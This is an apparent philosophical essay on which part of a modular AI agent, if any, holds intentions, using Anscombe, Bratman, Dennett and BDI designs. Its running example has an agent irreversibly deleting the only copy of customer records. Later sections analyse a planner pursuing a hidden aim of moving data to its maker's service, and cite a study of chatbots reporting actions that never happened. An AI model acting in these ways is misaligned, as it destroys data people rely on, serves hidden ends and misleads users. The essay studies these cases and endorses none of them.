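# Which part of a modular AI agent, if any, has its intentions

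## What are the parts of a modular AI agent, and what is an intention?

A modular AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals through separate parts, each of which its builders could replace without rebuilding the others. Most current ones run on large language models, programs that by themselves only continue the text they are given. A language model becomes part of an agent when other software treats some of its output as commands, carries them out (by running a search or deleting a file, for example), and returns the results to the model as more text.

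Modular AI agents commonly have four parts. The planner turns a goal and a description of the situation into steps. The executor carries out the steps by calling tools, which are programs that act on files, websites or databases. The memory stores text for use later in the task. The runtime is the ordinary software that connects the other parts. It calls the models, passes messages, stores state, enforces permissions and determines when the agent stops. Engineers also call it the scaffold, the harness or the orchestration layer.

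The planner and executor are roles, and one language model can fill both. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried all sixteen ways of assigning four commercial models to these roles. Four of the sixteen teams used the same model for both.

When a person deletes a file on purpose, the intention belongs to that person, and few would ask whether it is in the memory or the hand. The question is harder to avoid with a modular agent, because one part may hold the reason for an act while another performs it, and different firms may have built the two. Philosophers also disagree about what an intention is, so the answer depends on both how the agent works and which account of intention one accepts.

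### One cycle of a planner-executor agent

The web-browsing agent in *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows the cycle in a simple form. A user asks it to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor receives the plan and the current page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, and produces one action, a click on a particular link. After the page changes, the executor discards the old HTML. The planner receives the new state of the page, along with the earlier plans and actions, and writes a new plan.

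The second plan can include the contributor's name, which the first could not. Erdogan and colleagues point out that the plan thereby carries information forward through the task, so their agent needs no separate memory module. They replan after every step because the executor may keep following a fixed plan even when, for instance, a search returns nothing.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the runtime does in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The runtime assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive, from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a statement of which folders the agent may write to, and the user's message. It then sends the prompt to the model. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This loop ends when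 the model produces a message for the user instead of another request. When the accumulated text approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, the runtime replaces the history with a shorter stand-in.

Codex has no separate planner. The same model that edits files also revises the task plan, using a tool for updating it. Other designs separate these roles more sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern in which a central planner hands each tool task to another module and receives only a summary of what happened.

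*Scaling Managed Agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes the company's agent service, in which the part that lasts for the whole task is a log. The log records every event and is stored outside both the model and the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event, so nothing in the old harness needs to survive. The place where the agent runs its code can also be discarded and replaced.

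Designs also differ in how much they leave to the executor. Erdogan and colleagues want the plan to guide the executor while leaving it some flexibility. Jiang and colleagues instruct their planner to write a plan so complete that the executor needs "ZERO judgment calls". Yet they also instruct the executor to try another tool when a call fails and to work out any value the plan omitted, so it still has to use some judgment. The executor also handles far more text. In one run on financial questions, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens (word fragments) per task, while the executor took in 239,071, mostly because it reread the accumulated tool results at every turn.

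Two parts of an agent can interpret the same situation differently, even when they receive the same input. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a procedure for cases where the planner and actor disagree about an observation. The system sends both of them the conflicting interpretations, presumes neither is correct, and has both re-examine the observation before any action goes ahead. Without some such procedure, there may be no single answer to what the agent believes about the page.

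### The archive example

Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a month for data storage and asks its agent to cut the bill by 30%, or $3,000. The planner's input includes an inventory showing that folder 7 costs $3,200 a month and holds the only copy of some old customer records. The planner writes "delete folder 7", which would meet the target by cutting the bill 32%, to $6,800. The memory holds the goal and the plan. The executor receives the instruction, along with a notice from the storage service that deletion is permanent, and issues the call. The runtime confirms that the agent's account may delete folders and lets the call through.

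| Part | What it receives | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | The goal; the inventory, including the note that folder 7 is the only copy | "Delete folder 7" |
| Executor | "Delete folder 7"; the notice that deletion is permanent | A call to the storage service |
| Memory | The goal and the plan | The same text, when the runtime asks for it |
| Runtime | Messages to pass on; the executor's call | A permission check, then the deletion |

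The deletion is a disaster because folder 7 is the only copy and nobody can undo the deletion. The planner's input includes only the first of these facts, so it leaves open whether the service keeps deleted folders for a month in case of mistakes. The executor's input includes only the second, so it leaves open whether folder 7 is a duplicate.

The runtime did handle both sentences, but it only passed them along without interpreting them, and its permission check concerned only the account. The example also depends on a sparse memory. In a design like Anthropic's, with a log of everything that happened, both sentences would be in one file. That would make the disaster easier to prevent, because a single part could read the file and connect the two facts, but storing the sentences together would not by itself connect them.

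### Agency

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals in a way that responds to how the world is. Some philosophers use the word more strictly than others. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing one's surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, choosing among them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. They see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room.

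By that measure, it is easy to qualify as an agent, and a system and its parts can both do so. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can be an agent and also consist of agents. In the archive example, the planner would score on goals and planning, the executor mostly on initiating behaviour, and the whole system on nearly everything, so we need not choose only one of them as the agent. Intention is more demanding, and accounts of it differ.

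### Intention as acting for a reason

In the 1950s and 1960s, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson developed what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls the standard conception of action. It explains action through intentional action, and it ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason. The early version of the view equates the two. A reason combines a goal with an idea of how to reach it. Someone who turns on a light in order to see has the goal of seeing and believes the switch will help. If the light also alerts a burglar, the person has alerted the burglar, but not intentionally. An act can therefore be intentional under one description, such as "turning on the light", but not under another, such as "alerting the burglar".

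Under Anscombe's test, an act is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it. Zhang and Varshney explain in *Conceptualizing Agency* that, on this idea, an agent who acts intentionally can answer the question without watching herself and inferring the answer. Suppose someone asks the parts of the archive agent why the deletion was made. The only reason available to the executor is that the plan called for it. The planner has the reason for the plan, which is the storage bill.

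Human groups often divide things this way. Zhang and Varshney give the example of a ship's crew in a storm, where a sailor hauling a line may leave the full explanation to the captain and still take part in what the crew is intentionally doing. They deny that an AI system can take part in such an arrangement, because they think deferring to someone for a reason requires mutual recognition between conscious beings. They support that requirement with work on joint action among humans, but they mostly assume that AI systems lack consciousness. A reader who doubts either premise need not accept the conclusion.

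Davidson added a causal claim to the standard conception, which turned it into what philosophers call the standard theory. On this theory, an act is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry shows why the way matters, with the example of a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. The intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. In the archive example, the planner's text certainly helps to cause the deletion. That leaves open whether text passed from one program to another is the right kind of cause, and whether the text comes from any mental state.

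The philosopher David Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role of the agent within a person. Alfred Mele replied that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. Mele's reply works well against the idea that the goal stored in memory is what acts in the archive example. It has less force against the idea that the planner is what acts, because the planner at least takes in considerations and produces a choice.

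### Intention as a plan one has adopted

A reviewer can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Davidson's first theory dealt with reasons for present action, and he later accepted that it could not account for such intentions. Michael Bratman (1987) built an account around these cases. In his account, intentions are elements of plans, usually incomplete ones, and they differ from desires in the role they play in later thinking.

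*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sets out the details most clearly. It sketches a design for an artificial agent with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Thinking takes time, and the world changes while an agent thinks, so an agent that weighed every option afresh at every moment would never get anything done. Settled plans prevent this in three ways.

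First, an intention poses problems of means. Having decided to buy a book, an agent must at some point work out how to get to the shop and how to pay. Next, it rules out incompatible options: a plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, though not with a plan to buy it on a credit card. And it resists reconsideration. The resistance has limits, since an agent that never reopened a plan would miss changes that ought to matter, while one that reopened its plans at every surprise would lose the benefit of having them. Bratman and colleagues therefore include an override, a set of conditions under which a new option gets a hearing even though it conflicts with the plan. (They also mention that an agent can rely on its plans when forming other beliefs, for instance by assuming that it will be at a meeting it has decided to attend.)

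A plan that an agent has adopted is different from a plan that is only a recipe. A cook may know forty recipes and intend to make none of them tonight. "Delete folder 7" could be either kind of plan. As a string of text, it is a one-step recipe. Whether anything in the system has adopted it depends on whether it goes on to shape later steps, block others and survive small disturbances.

Philosophers have raised several objections to Bratman's theory, but the two described here do little to weaken the use of the three roles as a test. Some hold that there are no separate demands for consistency and coherence, and that all the rational pressure comes from ordinary reasons for acting. Another objection is that people do many things intentionally without planning them, so a theory of plans cannot be the whole theory of intentional action. An observer can still find out whether a plan in an AI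 agent constrains what comes next, without deciding whether it would be irrational for the plan not to.

### Intention as a successful way of predicting

Both accounts so far suggest looking for something inside the agent. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) starts instead with an observer predicting what a thing will do, and compares three ways of doing this. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's material. One who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers designed it to, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is in it. One who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its position and purpose, and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. This method works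 on people, and also on a chess computer that leaves a knight alone because taking it would mean losing a rook.

Dennett holds that if the strategy yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense, not just something convenient to describe as one. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies the term "intentional system" to anything predictable in this way, "whatever its innards". Most defenders of the standard theory disagree, because they hold that a thing has beliefs and intentions only if it has the right internal states, with the right content.

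Someone who adopts the stance still has to decide which system to apply it to. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to a system's interests and that its experience has made available. By this rule, the archive agent as a whole ought to believe both that folder 7 is the only copy and that deletion is permanent. If it also had the concern for customer records that a firm's agent ought to have, it would leave the folder alone, but this prediction fails. The prediction succeeds if we apply the stance to the executor alone and give it a desire to carry out instructions. One failure does not disqualify the whole agent, because Dennett lets the predictor start from perfect rationality and revise downwards, but the prediction still depends on whether the predictor treats the whole agent or only the executor as the system.

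A sceptical position holds that none of these attributions is literally true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the agency people ascribe to them. Part of its argument is that people confuse intentionality with intention. In philosophy, "intentionality" usually means aboutness, the property by which a word or thought refers to something. The words "folder 7" in the plan may well refer to folder 7, but that would not mean that anything in the system intends to delete it.

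### Four questions in one

"Where is the intention?" combines four questions: which part represents the aim, which part is committed to it, which part causes the behaviour, and who is accountable for the result. When a human acts, the answer to all four is normally that person. In the archive example, the answers could reasonably be the memory, the whole system, the planner and the firm, respectively.

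The aim is to cut the bill by 30%, and the memory stores a statement of that aim until the task ends. The planner receives a copy of the statement each time the runtime calls it. The executor never receives one, so if deletion proved impossible, it would have no basis in its input for suggesting another way to save money.

Being committed to a goal takes more than storing it. Suppose the deletion fails because another program has locked folder 7. On Bratman's account, a committed agent would look for other means to the same end. The executor might try the deletion again, but that would show persistence about the step, not about the bill. The planner might propose compressing other folders, but only if the runtime calls it again and the memory supplies the goal again. If the planner's work carries over between calls only through the text in memory, then the persistence belongs to the loop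 formed by the planner, memory, runtime and executor. A critic could answer that sending the same text round a loop is a poor substitute for commitment, but no single part has a better claim to being committed than the loop does.

The natural way to find which part caused an outcome is to change one part and hold the rest fixed. If the planner's line had been "compress folder 7", the records would have survived. Replacing the executor with another model that follows instructions just as readily would not have saved them, even though the executor made the call that destroyed them. This favours the planner, but not decisively, because an executor that stopped at the word "permanent" would have saved the records, and so would one different permission setting in the runtime. How much a part contributes therefore depends on what one imagines in its place.

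Answering for the deletion means explaining it, repairing what can be repaired and perhaps paying for the rest. The obvious candidates are people and organisations outside the system, such as the firm that set the target and gave its agent the power to delete, or the company that built an agent able to delete a folder without asking anyone. They may have to answer for the loss of the records even though none of them intended it.

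## Does the planner intend the plan it writes?

Of the four parts in the archive example, the planner has the best claim to an intention. Only the planner receives both the aim and the inventory, so only it can use them together to give a reason for deleting folder 7. This is strong support for its claim if acting intentionally means acting for a reason. Most people would say that a manager who tells an assistant to shred some files intends the shredding, and the planner seems to be in the manager's position.

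The manager, though, has also settled on getting rid of the files, and she would ask someone else if the assistant were on holiday. It is less clear that the planner has settled on anything, because it could write the same line in answer to a hypothetical question.

### Bratman's three roles

On Bratman's account, an intention poses problems about means, rules out conflicting options and resists reconsideration.

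The planner solves a problem about means by finding $3,000 of savings, but the firm set that problem. If the plan is an intention, it should raise further problems of its own, such as how to get a confirmation code if the storage service requires one. As with the locked folder, the planner can work on such a problem only if the runtime calls it again.

To test whether the plan rules out conflicting options, suppose the deletion is due at midnight, and at noon the sales team asks the same agent to write next week to every customer in the old records. Someone who intended to delete the records would see the conflict. The planner can take the conflict into account only if the runtime includes the pending deletion in the prompt with the new request. Otherwise, the system will contain two incompatible plans, neither of which affects the other.

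Resistance to reconsideration also depends on what is in the prompt. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a planner that receives the same input twice may propose deleting folder 7 the first time and compressing folder 3 the second. An agent that planned from scratch at every step could keep alternating between the two. Erdogan and colleagues include the earlier plans in their planner's prompt each time it replans, which makes some continuity possible.

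So the planner can fill all three roles, but only with help from the memory and the runtime. Someone who attributes the intentions to the planner could reply that people need help too. A person who would forget a dental appointment without a diary still intends to go, and nobody thinks the intention belongs to the diary. This is a good reply for designs like Codex, where the model can revise its own task plan with a tool. It is weaker where the runtime alone determines which stored text the planner receives and when, because the planner then can't decide to consult its memory the way a person can decide to open a diary.

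### Planning for an aim one does not have

*Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the ingredients of agency can exist separately. It uses cases like Google Maps, which can work out how to get to an airport, though few people would say that it wants to be there. The four ingredients are goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. Goals are what an agent acts to achieve. Situational awareness is its grasp of the circumstances, including which facts matter. Planning capacity produces courses of action, and implementation capacity (tools, money or employees, for instance) carries them out. A human normally has all four, but a system can get them from different places.

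| Arrangement | What the helper supplies | What the other party supplies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning advisor | Planning | The goal, a description of the situation, and the means to act | A coach, or a chatbot that suggests what to do |
| Planning oracle | Planning and situational awareness | The goal and the means to act | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment at home |
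| Agentic tool | The means to act, with some local planning and awareness | The goal and the choice of task | An employee who builds a website to a client's brief |
| Agent for a passive party | Everything except the goal | The goal | A doctor who follows the wishes of a patient in a coma |

In this scheme, planning capacity is a function that takes a goal and a description of a choice, and returns a description of an action that would be somewhat effective for that goal. The planner in the archive example fits this definition well. It most resembles a planning advisor, because it is given the inventory. If it could query the storage service itself, it would be closer to an oracle, but the goal would still be someone else's.

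The comparison with an advisor is imperfect because a client can ignore advice. In the archive example, nobody considers the planner's line before the runtime passes it to the executor, so the planner's output works more like an order than advice, even if the planner has no goal of its own.

People can also plan for goals they do not have. owencb gives the example of working out how to break into a house. A homeowner might do this to choose better locks, and might reason just as a burglar would. Similarly, suppose the firm in the archive example first runs its agent in a rehearsal mode, where the runtime saves the plan in a report instead of sending it to the executor. The planner receives the same input as in a live run and writes the same words. If the planner intends nothing in the rehearsal, then nothing inside it amounts to an intention in the live run either, and any difference in intention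 must come from the other parts.

One could accept that the planner intends the deletion both times. An officer who orders an attack over the telephone, not knowing that the line is dead, still intends the attack. But when she discovers the fault, she will look for another way to send the order. The planner will do something comparable only if the runtime calls it again with information about what happened.

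Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, objects more generally that a planner may generate sequences of actions without understanding their significance. On this theory, a system is an agent because of how perception, intent, constraints, feedback and a sense of what matters work together over time, so capable components alone are not enough. The paper reports no experiments, so it mostly offers a way of using the word "agency". The archive planner does illustrate the point about significance, since it proposed deleting folder 7 even though the inventory it was given listed that folder as the only copy.

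### Ulterior motives

The argument that the planner doesn't intend its plan has so far assumed that it has no aims beyond those it is given. Human advisers can have other aims, which is why people who take advice from consultants worry about conflicts of interest. owencb thinks that planning without ulterior motives is possible in principle, because people can plan hypothetically. In practice, developers might find it hard to build a strong general-purpose planner without accidentally giving it some goal-directed tendency, or they might give it one deliberately.

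The essay distinguishes ulterior motives from bias. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law gives a restricted range of advice, but is not trying to gain anything by it. Such constraints seem much less worrying than a hidden goal.

Suppose the company that makes the archive agent's planner also sells storage, and the planner's plans often move folders to that company's service. One could change the stated goal from cutting the bill to speeding up searches and see whether the plans still include the move. If they do, the planner might only have a habit of recommending one supplier. If the planner also found new ways to move the folders there after the firm had blocked the obvious one, that would be better evidence of an aim. There would then be fairly good reason to say that the planner has an intention of its own, though the intention would be to move the folders, not to cut the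 bill.

### Software that stores its intentions

The designers of belief-desire-intention (BDI) software separated planning from intending decades before language-model agents existed. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, one store holds recipes, or beliefs about which actions produce which effects, and another holds the plans the agent has adopted. A means-end reasoner takes an adopted but incomplete plan, such as reading a certain book today, and proposes ways to fill it in, such as going to the library or the bookshop. Another component proposes options when the agent's surroundings change.

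A filter then removes any of these proposals that conflict with adopted plans, unless they meet the conditions for an override. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options and produces an intention, which joins the store of adopted plans. The planner of a modern agent corresponds most closely to the means-end reasoner, which in this design produces only options.

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) turned the idea into a program loop. On each pass, the program generates options from a queue of recent events, selects some, adds those to its store of intentions, and carries out any action that is due. It then collects new events and removes the intentions it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

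One application was OASIS, an air traffic system on trial at Sydney airport, in which one component set the landing order. It kept to its chosen order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate, although standard decision theory would require it to. Rao and Georgeff call this single-minded commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses to accept beliefs that conflict with its commitments, while an open-minded one will also give up an intention when its desires change.

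Intentions do not always need a separate store. Rao and Georgeff say that a system can fit their theory without separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. They use separate structures because these make a system easier to build, check and communicate with. The contents of a database labelled "intentions" are intentions only if they affect what the rest of the system does.

Some recent language-model agents again include a store of intentions. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), an intention is a record outside the language model, with an objective, an optional condition for activating it, a mark showing whether it recurs, and references to the observations behind it. A controller checks the references and protects those observations from routine deletion. The agent has a pending intention only if the record is in the current set. An old objective in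 the history does not count, so the design separates what the agent once planned from what it is still committed to.

*Use and Disuse* (2026) instructs the model to keep a stack of intentions, with the broadest purpose at the bottom. Each intention has a label, a reason and a completion condition. Reading a file or running a command is only a means, so it does not go on the stack. A purpose stays on the stack when an attempt to achieve it fails. In the archive example, the stack would contain "cut the storage bill", and the deletion would be one way of doing that.

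### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent can give up a goal. The central notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the definition in a form that comes to this:

```
P-GOAL(x, p)  ≡  CHOOSE(x, LATER p)
              ∧  BEL(x, ¬p)
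              ∧  BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),  ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p) )
```

Here x is the agent and p is the condition it wants to bring about. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever happens, a happens first. In words, the agent has chosen a future in which p comes about, believes that p is not yet true, and will not abandon that choice until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true. An intention is then a persistent goal in which p is the condition that the agent itself has knowingly done something.

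In the archive example, let p be "the monthly bill is $7,000 or less". The memory stores p. The planner can conclude that p is true, from a new bill of $6,800, or that p is impossible, from an inventory with nothing left to remove. But other parts can also end the pursuit of p. For example, the runtime might reach its step limit, or replace a long history with a summary that omits the target. In both cases, the pursuit would end without any part having concluded that the target was met or out of reach. So only the planner can drop the goal for a reason the definition allows, and it cannot stop the other parts from dropping the goal for other reasons.

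The definition also makes commitment to a single step look too rigid. Suppose that, before the deletion happens, the storage company cuts all its prices by 30%. The bill falls to $7,000, and the firm has what it wanted. An agent with a persistent goal of removing folder 7 would continue, because the folder still exists and the agent can still delete it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call this kind of commitment fanatical. Cohen and Levesque also allow a relative commitment, which an agent keeps only while certain other beliefs or goals remain in place. The deletion ought to be relative to the target for the bill. The planner's input links the two, so the planner could withdraw the step if the runtime passed it the new prices in time.

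Creel and colleagues try to repair several faults that the logician Munindar Singh found in the original theory. One fault is that, in the theory, an agent cannot intentionally perform the same action twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the thing is not yet done, and after the first time it is done. They solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome, so a lumberjack's second chop is meant to make a deeper cut than the first. Another fault is that, under certain assumptions, an agent's goal is bound to come true even if the agent does nothing. They respond by assuming that agents do not put things off forever.

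The first repair matters for the planner because, if an agent intends an action only as a way of producing some outcome, the words "delete folder 7" do not express a complete intention. A complete intention would also link the deletion to the bill, and that link is in the planner's input but not in the line it passes on.

### Tests of commitments and plans

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that will not run again until the user writes. They gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. The model had no tools in one setup and basic tools in the others, either alone or with a scheduler, a lasting memory, or a way to pass work to human staff.

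Without tools or information about when they would run, four small open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) failed in 45.9% of replies. They promised something the system could not do in 37.2% of replies and reported an action that had never happened in another 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, although it also judged the replies. Human checks showed that the judge labeled too many replies as failures, but even after removing every such disagreement, Tang and colleagues put the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or more.

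Adding a scheduler reduced the small models' failures to 14.8%. Telling the models in plain sentences what their runtime could do cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made almost no difference when they had a scheduler. Some of the remaining failures were promises the system could have kept. Excluding replies that mainly asked for more details, the models failed to call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it.

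These are promises to users, which differ from intentions because a person can sincerely intend something that turns out to be impossible. But they show that the wording is weak evidence of what a system will do. Two systems can both write "I'll remind you at 9 am", but something will happen at nine only in the one where the model has called a scheduler. The same would be true of the archive planner's plan if it wrote "delete folder 7 at midnight".

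*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked the other part of the case for the planner, its ability to connect means to ends. The researchers wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as moving parcels by truck and aeroplane or assigning hospital beds. Each task had a hidden formal model that determined whether every action was possible and whether any plan could succeed. Ten of the tasks had no solution. The researchers ran 1,800 trials with four language models, six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three designs for agents that acted step by step.

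The best planner, which had to write the whole plan in advance, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, compared with 40% for the best step-by-step agent, even though an agent could always have written a full plan first and then carried it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the complete plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. All were old by late 2026 and none was trained for long reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

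A plan with an impossible step does not connect means to ends, however sensible it looks. Such plans weaken the claim that these planners had worked out how to achieve their aims, but they do not show that the planners lacked intentions, because people often intend things and plan them badly. A perfect score would not show that a planner had intentions either, since a route finder can plan very well.

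The unsolvable tasks bear more directly on commitment, but the results are better evidence that the systems fail to recognise impossible tasks than that they cling to their goals. The systems recognised unsolvable tasks in 32 of 360 trials (8.9%), and they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues contrast this with Cohen and Levesque's rational agent, which drops a goal once it believes the goal is unachievable. But under that definition, an agent that has not noticed the impossibility has no reason to drop its goal. The trials also show little about persistence, because an impossible action ended the trial, and about nine in ten of the step-by-step agents' failures on these tasks ended that way.

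### When a plan is only a proposal

A plan that still has to be chosen is only a proposal. If the archive planner listed five ways to save $3,000 and a manager picked one, listing them would not mean that the planner intended any of them. The same would be true if another component made the choice, as the deliberation process does in the design by Bratman and colleagues.

The archive example has no such step. The planner writes one plan and the runtime sends it on, so any choice among the options happened when the planner wrote the line. It is fair to call that the planner's decision. To become an intention in Bratman's sense, the decision has to last beyond the call that produced it and fill the three roles.

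The deletion went through at once, so the plan had no time to do any of this. Whether the plan was an intention depends on what the system would have done if the deletion had failed. If the runtime would have called the planner again, with the goal and the failed plan in its prompt, the system intended to cut the bill and had adopted the deletion as its means. The planner would have supplied the decision, and the memory and runtime would have made it last. If the runtime would have stopped at the first error, the planner made a decision and the system carried it out, but there was no intention in Bratman's sense.

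A planner could have an intention by itself if it both kept its own record of the plans it had adopted and controlled when it returned to them. It would then do much of what the memory and the runtime do in the archive example.

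## Does the executor intend what it carries out?

The planner decided on the deletion, but the executor made the call that destroyed the records. Whether the executor acted intentionally depends partly on how we describe what it did. The best-known illustration is in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). The digital essay *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, reprints the passage with commentary.

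A man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. The people living there lead a state that is exterminating the Jews, and someone has poisoned the water at its source, hoping that better people will replace them. The man is moving his arm up and down, and with that one movement he is also pumping water, filling the tank, poisoning the household, beating out a rhythm with the pump and casting a shadow on a rockery.

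Anscombe asks her question "Why?" separately about each description of what the man is doing. The question does not apply to a description if he can truthfully answer that he didn't know he was doing that. He will probably give this answer about the rhythm, but he can't give it about the poisoning, because in Anscombe's version the poisoner has told him everything. If the poisoner had kept quiet, the man could truthfully say that he didn't know he was poisoning anyone.

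The man moves his arm to pump water, pumps to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. Anscombe counts this as one action with four intentional descriptions, where each later description gives the intention behind the one before it.

### What the executor could intend

The archive example has a similar chain, in which the system calls a function in order to delete folder 7 and deletes folder 7 in order to cut the bill. But here no single part has the whole chain in its input. The table shows how much of the chain is in the executor's input, assuming that an executor can have intentions at all.

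| Description of the act | What the executor's input says about it | Could the executor intend it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling the delete function | How to use the function | Yes |
| Deleting folder 7 | The instruction to do so | Yes |
| Deleting folder 7 permanently | The notice that deletion is permanent | It could do so knowingly, perhaps without aiming at it |
| Cutting the storage bill | Nothing | No |
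| Destroying the only copy of the records | Nothing | No |

A language model in the executor's role might infer that the firm wants to save money, since people often delete old folders for that reason, but this inference would not give it the aim of saving money. Anscombe points out that nobody can do something in order to achieve a result while accepting that it will not achieve that result. Suppose the storage contract has a minimum charge, so deleting folder 7 saves nothing. A planner given that fact would have to give up the deletion as a way of cutting the bill. The same fact would not require the executor to give up anything, because it was only deleting the folder.

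The destruction of the records may still be something the executor did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and Davidson both hold that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If the executor intended to call the function, it destroyed the only copy of the records, though not intentionally. If it intended nothing, the deletion was not its action in this sense.

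The executor has to read the storage service's reply to find out whether it has deleted anything, but it may still have intended the deletion. Although people usually know what they are doing without having to look, they sometimes have to check too. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, discusses someone who tries to make ten carbon copies at once and can't tell whether it has worked until he checks. If it has, he made ten copies intentionally. Speaks accepts a weaker condition from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, that the agent only has to be doing something in the belief that he is doing it. An executor could meet this condition by believing that it was calling a function, if it can believe anything.

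### Side effects the executor knows about

The executor's input includes the fact that deletion is permanent, so it did not act in ignorance of that. Anscombe considers a pumper who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. In her view, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional. She also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so.

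The philosopher Sarah Paul uses this case to pose a puzzle about two gardeners. One pumps the poisoned water to kill the household, and the other pumps it for his wages, indifferent to the water's effect. They make the same movements and know the same facts. Paul argues that if what someone intends depends only on what he knows, as Anscombe's followers hold, both gardeners poison the household intentionally.

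Van Miltenburg (2012), in *Practical Knowledge and Foreseen Side Effects*, replies that the knowledge plays a different role in each gardener. The murderer pumps only because he knows that pumping will poison the household, while the other would have pumped anyway. Paul explains the difference by mental states she calls commitments. Van Miltenburg thinks this only renames the problem, but they agree that if the water turned out to be harmless, the murderer would look for another way to kill the household and the other gardener would not.

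This test is useful for an AI agent because an engineer can run it without settling what mental states are. For example, the engineer could change the notice to say that deleted folders stay recoverable for a month. If the executor still makes the same call and does nothing to empty the bin, permanence was only a side effect.

Suppose the service reports success but the folder is still there. An executor that marks the step as done was aiming, at most, to make the call. One that checks, finds the folder and tries another method was aiming to delete it. Neither would do anything about the bill. So "deleting folder 7" may describe what one executor intends but not what another intends, even when both receive the same instruction.

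### The Reality Requirement

An executor might pass this test and still seem to be carrying out somebody else's intention. A puppet can reach for a cup again after missing it, because the puppeteer pulls the string again.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss puppets in *AI Wellbeing*, where they argue that AI agents built around language models can have beliefs and desires. They worry that the theories they rely on imply that too many things have beliefs. In one of their cases, a novelist gives her characters detailed beliefs and desires, then works out at each stage what they would do. The characters seem to have states that play the roles of beliefs, but hardly anyone thinks they have minds.

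A marionette could behave in an arbitrarily complicated way without having a mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that this is because the puppeteer's mental states about its behaviour explain everything it does. Under what they call the Reality Requirement, a thing has beliefs and desires of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without appealing to someone else's beliefs and desires about that behaviour. They think this excludes fictional characters and, more controversially, corporations.

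The requirement concerns only beliefs and desires about the behaviour itself. Processes in a person's brain help explain everything the person does, but they don't make the person a puppet. Similarly, the company that trained a model may want it to follow instructions, but the company isn't the puppeteer in the archive example, because nobody at the company knows about folder 7.

### From fixed tool to local planner

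Suppose the planner does have beliefs and desires, wants folder 7 gone, and writes out the complete call. The executor is ten lines of code that submit whatever they receive. Everything this executor does comes from what the planner wanted it to do, so by the Reality Requirement it has no intentions.

Other executors have more to work out for themselves.

| What the executor receives | What it works out for itself | Whose beliefs and desires would explain the deletion |
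| --- | --- | --- |
| The complete call | Nothing | The planner's |
| "Delete folder 7" | Which tool to use, and what to do if a call fails | The planner's, with the executor's explaining the method |
| "Delete folder 7 unless there is a good reason not to" | The method, and whether to go ahead | Both |
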